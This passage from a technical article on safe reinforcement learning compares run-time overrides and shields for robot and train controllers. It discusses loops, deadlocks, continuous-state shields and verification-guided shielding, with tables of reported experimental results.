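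The formal definition assumes a single modifier, although Ashrov and Katz write that a collection of scenarios could implement it. Several modifiers would raise the question of order again, because the result of combining changes, unlike that of combining blocks, can depend on the order in which they are applied. If one rule halves the rate and another sets a minimum of 6, a request for 10 becomes 6 when the halving comes first and 5 when the minimum does. Designers would have to decide which rule comes last, and avoiding such ambiguity was one of Katz's reasons for using scenarios.

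### Overriding compared with training

Adding a rule through training requires another run, and the resulting network may still break the rule, as verification showed for some of the wheeled robot's networks. An override blocks every violation it can detect as soon as designers install it. But the network doesn't learn from the override, so it may output the forbidden action every time the same situation arises. The replacement action may also lead to states that were absent from the network's training.

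In a hypothetical example, a box stands between the robot and its target. During training, the network always drove the robot forward from this position and crashed, which ended the episode, so training never covered what happens after a turn there. Designers then add a rule that blocks forward moves near obstacles.

| Step | What the robot observes | Highest-scoring action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
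| 1 | box and target ahead | forward | left (second choice) |
| 2 | clear path ahead, target to the right | right | right |
| 3 | same as step 1 | forward | left |

The robot repeats these turns forever, so it never reaches its destination, even though it never breaks the rule. A network trained with the rule might have learned a way around the box.

The replacement action may also be a poor one. If the network gives forward a probability of 0.98 and the override rule blocks it, the choice between left and right depends on how the network splits the remaining 0.02, and training may have done little to improve that split.

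Additional rules can break the loop, but they can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the designers forbid turning when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear, defined as a front reading above 0.20 metres. The obstacle rule blocks forward moves below 0.22 metres. The robot drives straight towards its target, covering 5 centimetres per step. If a step leaves it with a front reading between 0.20 and 0.22 metres, the rules block both turning and moving forward.

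| Front reading | Blocked actions | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 m | left, right | forward |
| 0.26 m | left, right | forward |
| 0.21 m | left, right, forward | none |

In Katz's design, the program then terminates. A small robot that stops in front of a wall does little harm, but an aircraft needs a control command at every step.

Katz gives an example with two actions. One rule requires the second action for certain inputs, and another blocks that action after three uses in a row. If the inputs stay the same, no action is permitted at the fourth decision. He recommends searching for deadlocks after adding each rule. The search can treat the network as a scenario that may choose any action, so a program that passes can't deadlock, whichever network it is used with. But the search wouldn't flag the endless turning, because the robot always has a permitted action.

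### Shields that always leave an action

A shield also guards an agent at run time, but a program computes its permitted actions from a formal specification, usually together with a model of the environment. If the shield permits the set of actions ∇(*s*) in state *s*, and the policy π picks one of them, the shield leaves that choice alone. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the condition as

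$$\pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \implies \pi_\nabla(s) = \pi(s)$$

where π<sub>∇</sub> is the policy with the shield in place.

A shield can also look ahead. Let *W* be the largest set of safe states that each have at least one action certain to keep the system in *W*. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to do so, so a system that starts in *W* always has a permitted action.

Suppose a train must not pass a barrier. At each step, it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, then travels a distance equal to its new speed. It is 2 units from the barrier with a speed of 1. A rule that checks only the next step allows it to accelerate, because it would travel 2 units and reach the barrier without passing it. But its speed would then be 2, so even if it braked at the next step, it would travel 1 more unit and pass the barrier. A shield blocks the acceleration and still allows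 the train to hold its speed or brake.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also uses trains, and its fallback is braking, which the controller always permits. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the fallback is a simple program. The guard predicts the next state and replaces the network's action with the program's if that state lies outside the region where the program has been proved safe.

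For some specifications, no shield exists. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two integers, *x* from the environment and *y* from the system. If *x* is below 2, *y* must be greater than 1 at the next step. If *x* is 2 or more, *y* must be less than *x* at the same step. When the environment produces 1 and then 2, *y* must be greater than 1 and less than 2 at the second step, which is impossible for an integer. The paper's method searches for short sequences like this one so that designers can see where their requirements conflict.

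### Shields for continuous states

Early shields handled a limited number of states and actions, but a real robot has continuous positions and speeds. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield for a robot that chooses how far to turn and drive at each step. Before deployment, a program checks that the requirements leave at least one permitted action in every state the specification covers. At run time, the shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, and an optional optimiser picks the permitted action that changes the robot's turn the least.

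They tested agents of varying quality in 500 runs each. The table shows a fully trained agent and the same agent without its distance readings.

| Guard | Fully trained: success | Fully trained: collisions | Without readings: success | Without readings: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| collision and loop rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
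| both, with the optimiser | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

With only the collision rules, the weak agent neither crashed nor arrived in about 60% of its runs. Kim and colleagues report that the shield turned unsafe runs into timeouts in which the robot moved back and forth, much like the robot in front of the box. The loop rules helped both agents by stopping the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place.

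The shield assumes that designers know how the robot moves, that its movements are deterministic, and that its sensors detect the obstacles. The remaining 1% of collisions came from obstacles that the distance sensors missed. Kim and colleagues also list the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem.

Their tests show why the check before deployment matters. With a 100-step memory for the loop rules and a coarse division of the actions, 336 of 500 episodes reached a state with no permitted action. With a finer division, no episode did, but the check showed that such a state was still possible.

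Other designs rely on weaker assumptions but also give weaker guarantees. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps the system in a safe set with a probability of at least 1 − ε at each step. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 37%, though the actual probability may be much higher. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces handwritten constraints with a learned function that estimates whether the system will stay safe over the next steps. This could help when designers can't write the constraints down, but the shield's reliability then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

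### Shielding only where there is no proof

A shield that checks every action can slow an agent down considerably. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) switch the shield on only where they have no proof that the network is safe. A sampling tool first divides the input range into regions that look safe and regions that don't, and the verifier Marabou then checks the ones that look safe. The method merges the remaining regions into larger ones, so the agent can quickly check whether its current input is in one of them.

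They tested five agents on each of two tasks: Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, and robot navigation without a map. In Particle World, none of the five agents collided in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them.

| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Share of steps with the guided shield on | Slowdown with the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
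| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29–45% | 13 to 22 times |
| robot navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Verification took about two hours per agent in Particle World. For robot navigation, the researchers skipped the Marabou step to save time, so those results have only the sampling tool's probabilistic guarantee. The method also requires a model of how the agent and its environment behave.

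The full shield in Particle World changed 5–11% of the actions, although the unshielded agents' collision rates were only 0.2–0.6%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but the shield may have blocked many harmless actions, or the agents may have stayed near obstacles and kept proposing the same forbidden move.

Large models that process images and language are far too big for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore uses a large model to interpret the scene and a small network to choose the action. The small network has two layers of 32 neurons and also receives simple safety readings, such as distances. A verification tool searches for regions where the small network acts safely whatever the large model outputs, and the system uses a shield in the remaining regions.

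| Task | Input range certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

The shield eliminated violations in all four settings. But it lowered the success rate of the indoor robot with the off-the-shelf model by almost 12 percentage points, although only 2.7% of that robot's runs had contained a violation without it. Most of the lost runs would apparently have reached the goal without a shield. The shield caused this drop by replacing only about one action in ninety, which fits the concern that a replacement can lead to situations the network handles badly.

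The certificate is also weaker than it sounds. It gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified range is unsafe, but a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If it visits some inputs 100 times as often as it would if visits were spread evenly, the paper's bound for the custom indoor model allows violations on up to 39% of steps. The tests, which found no violations, are therefore better evidence than the bound.

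The researchers also tested a physical robot over 18 episodes. It reached its goal in 61.1% of them with or without the shield, but collisions fell from 27.8% to zero when the shield was on. With so few episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as about 15%.

### Training first, then overriding what remains

Training and overriding could make up for each other's weaknesses. Training should make forbidden proposals rare, so the override seldom acts and the network mostly stays in familiar states. Because the override catches the remaining violations, a slightly weak training penalty matters less, and designers can choose a milder one that disturbs the main task less.

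Several experiments come close to measuring this combination. Ashrov and Katz trained their robots with the constrained method of Corsi and colleagues before adding overrides. But they didn't include *ConservativeAction* among the trained rules, count violations of those rules, or train a comparison group without them. Corsi, Kim and Fox penalised collisions when training their indoor robots and then added a shield, but they didn't test a shielded robot trained without that penalty.

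Kim and colleagues' results are mixed on whether an override works better when the network has also trained on the rule. Under the same collision rules, the fully trained agent succeeded in 87% of runs and the agent without distance readings in 40%, which suggests that an override works better on a competent network. However, the weak agent couldn't detect obstacles, a much greater handicap than not having trained on a rule. In their version of Particle World, four agents had to cross a map without getting too close to one another. The agents hadn't been trained to keep their distance, and without the shield 35–49% of runs ended in a collision. The shield eliminated collisions and raised success from 53–66% to 93–97%. In an open space where the shield has full information, training on the rule may add little.

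None of these experiments compares training alone, overriding alone and both together on the same rules. The wheeled robot would suit this comparison, since Corsi and colleagues already have networks trained with and without its three rules. Researchers could run both groups of networks with the same scenarios as overrides, then count how often the scenarios override a network's action and how many robots reach their destination. They would first have to make sure that the rules always leave an acceptable action.

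Designers can also keep the guard on during training. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by turning the shield into an action mask. If the guard replaces actions instead, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward on the executed action, not only on the proposed one. Otherwise, when the robot in front of the box proposes forward and the guard turns it left, the algorithm credits the result of the turn to the forward move. The network could then learn to drive at the box and rely on the guard even more.
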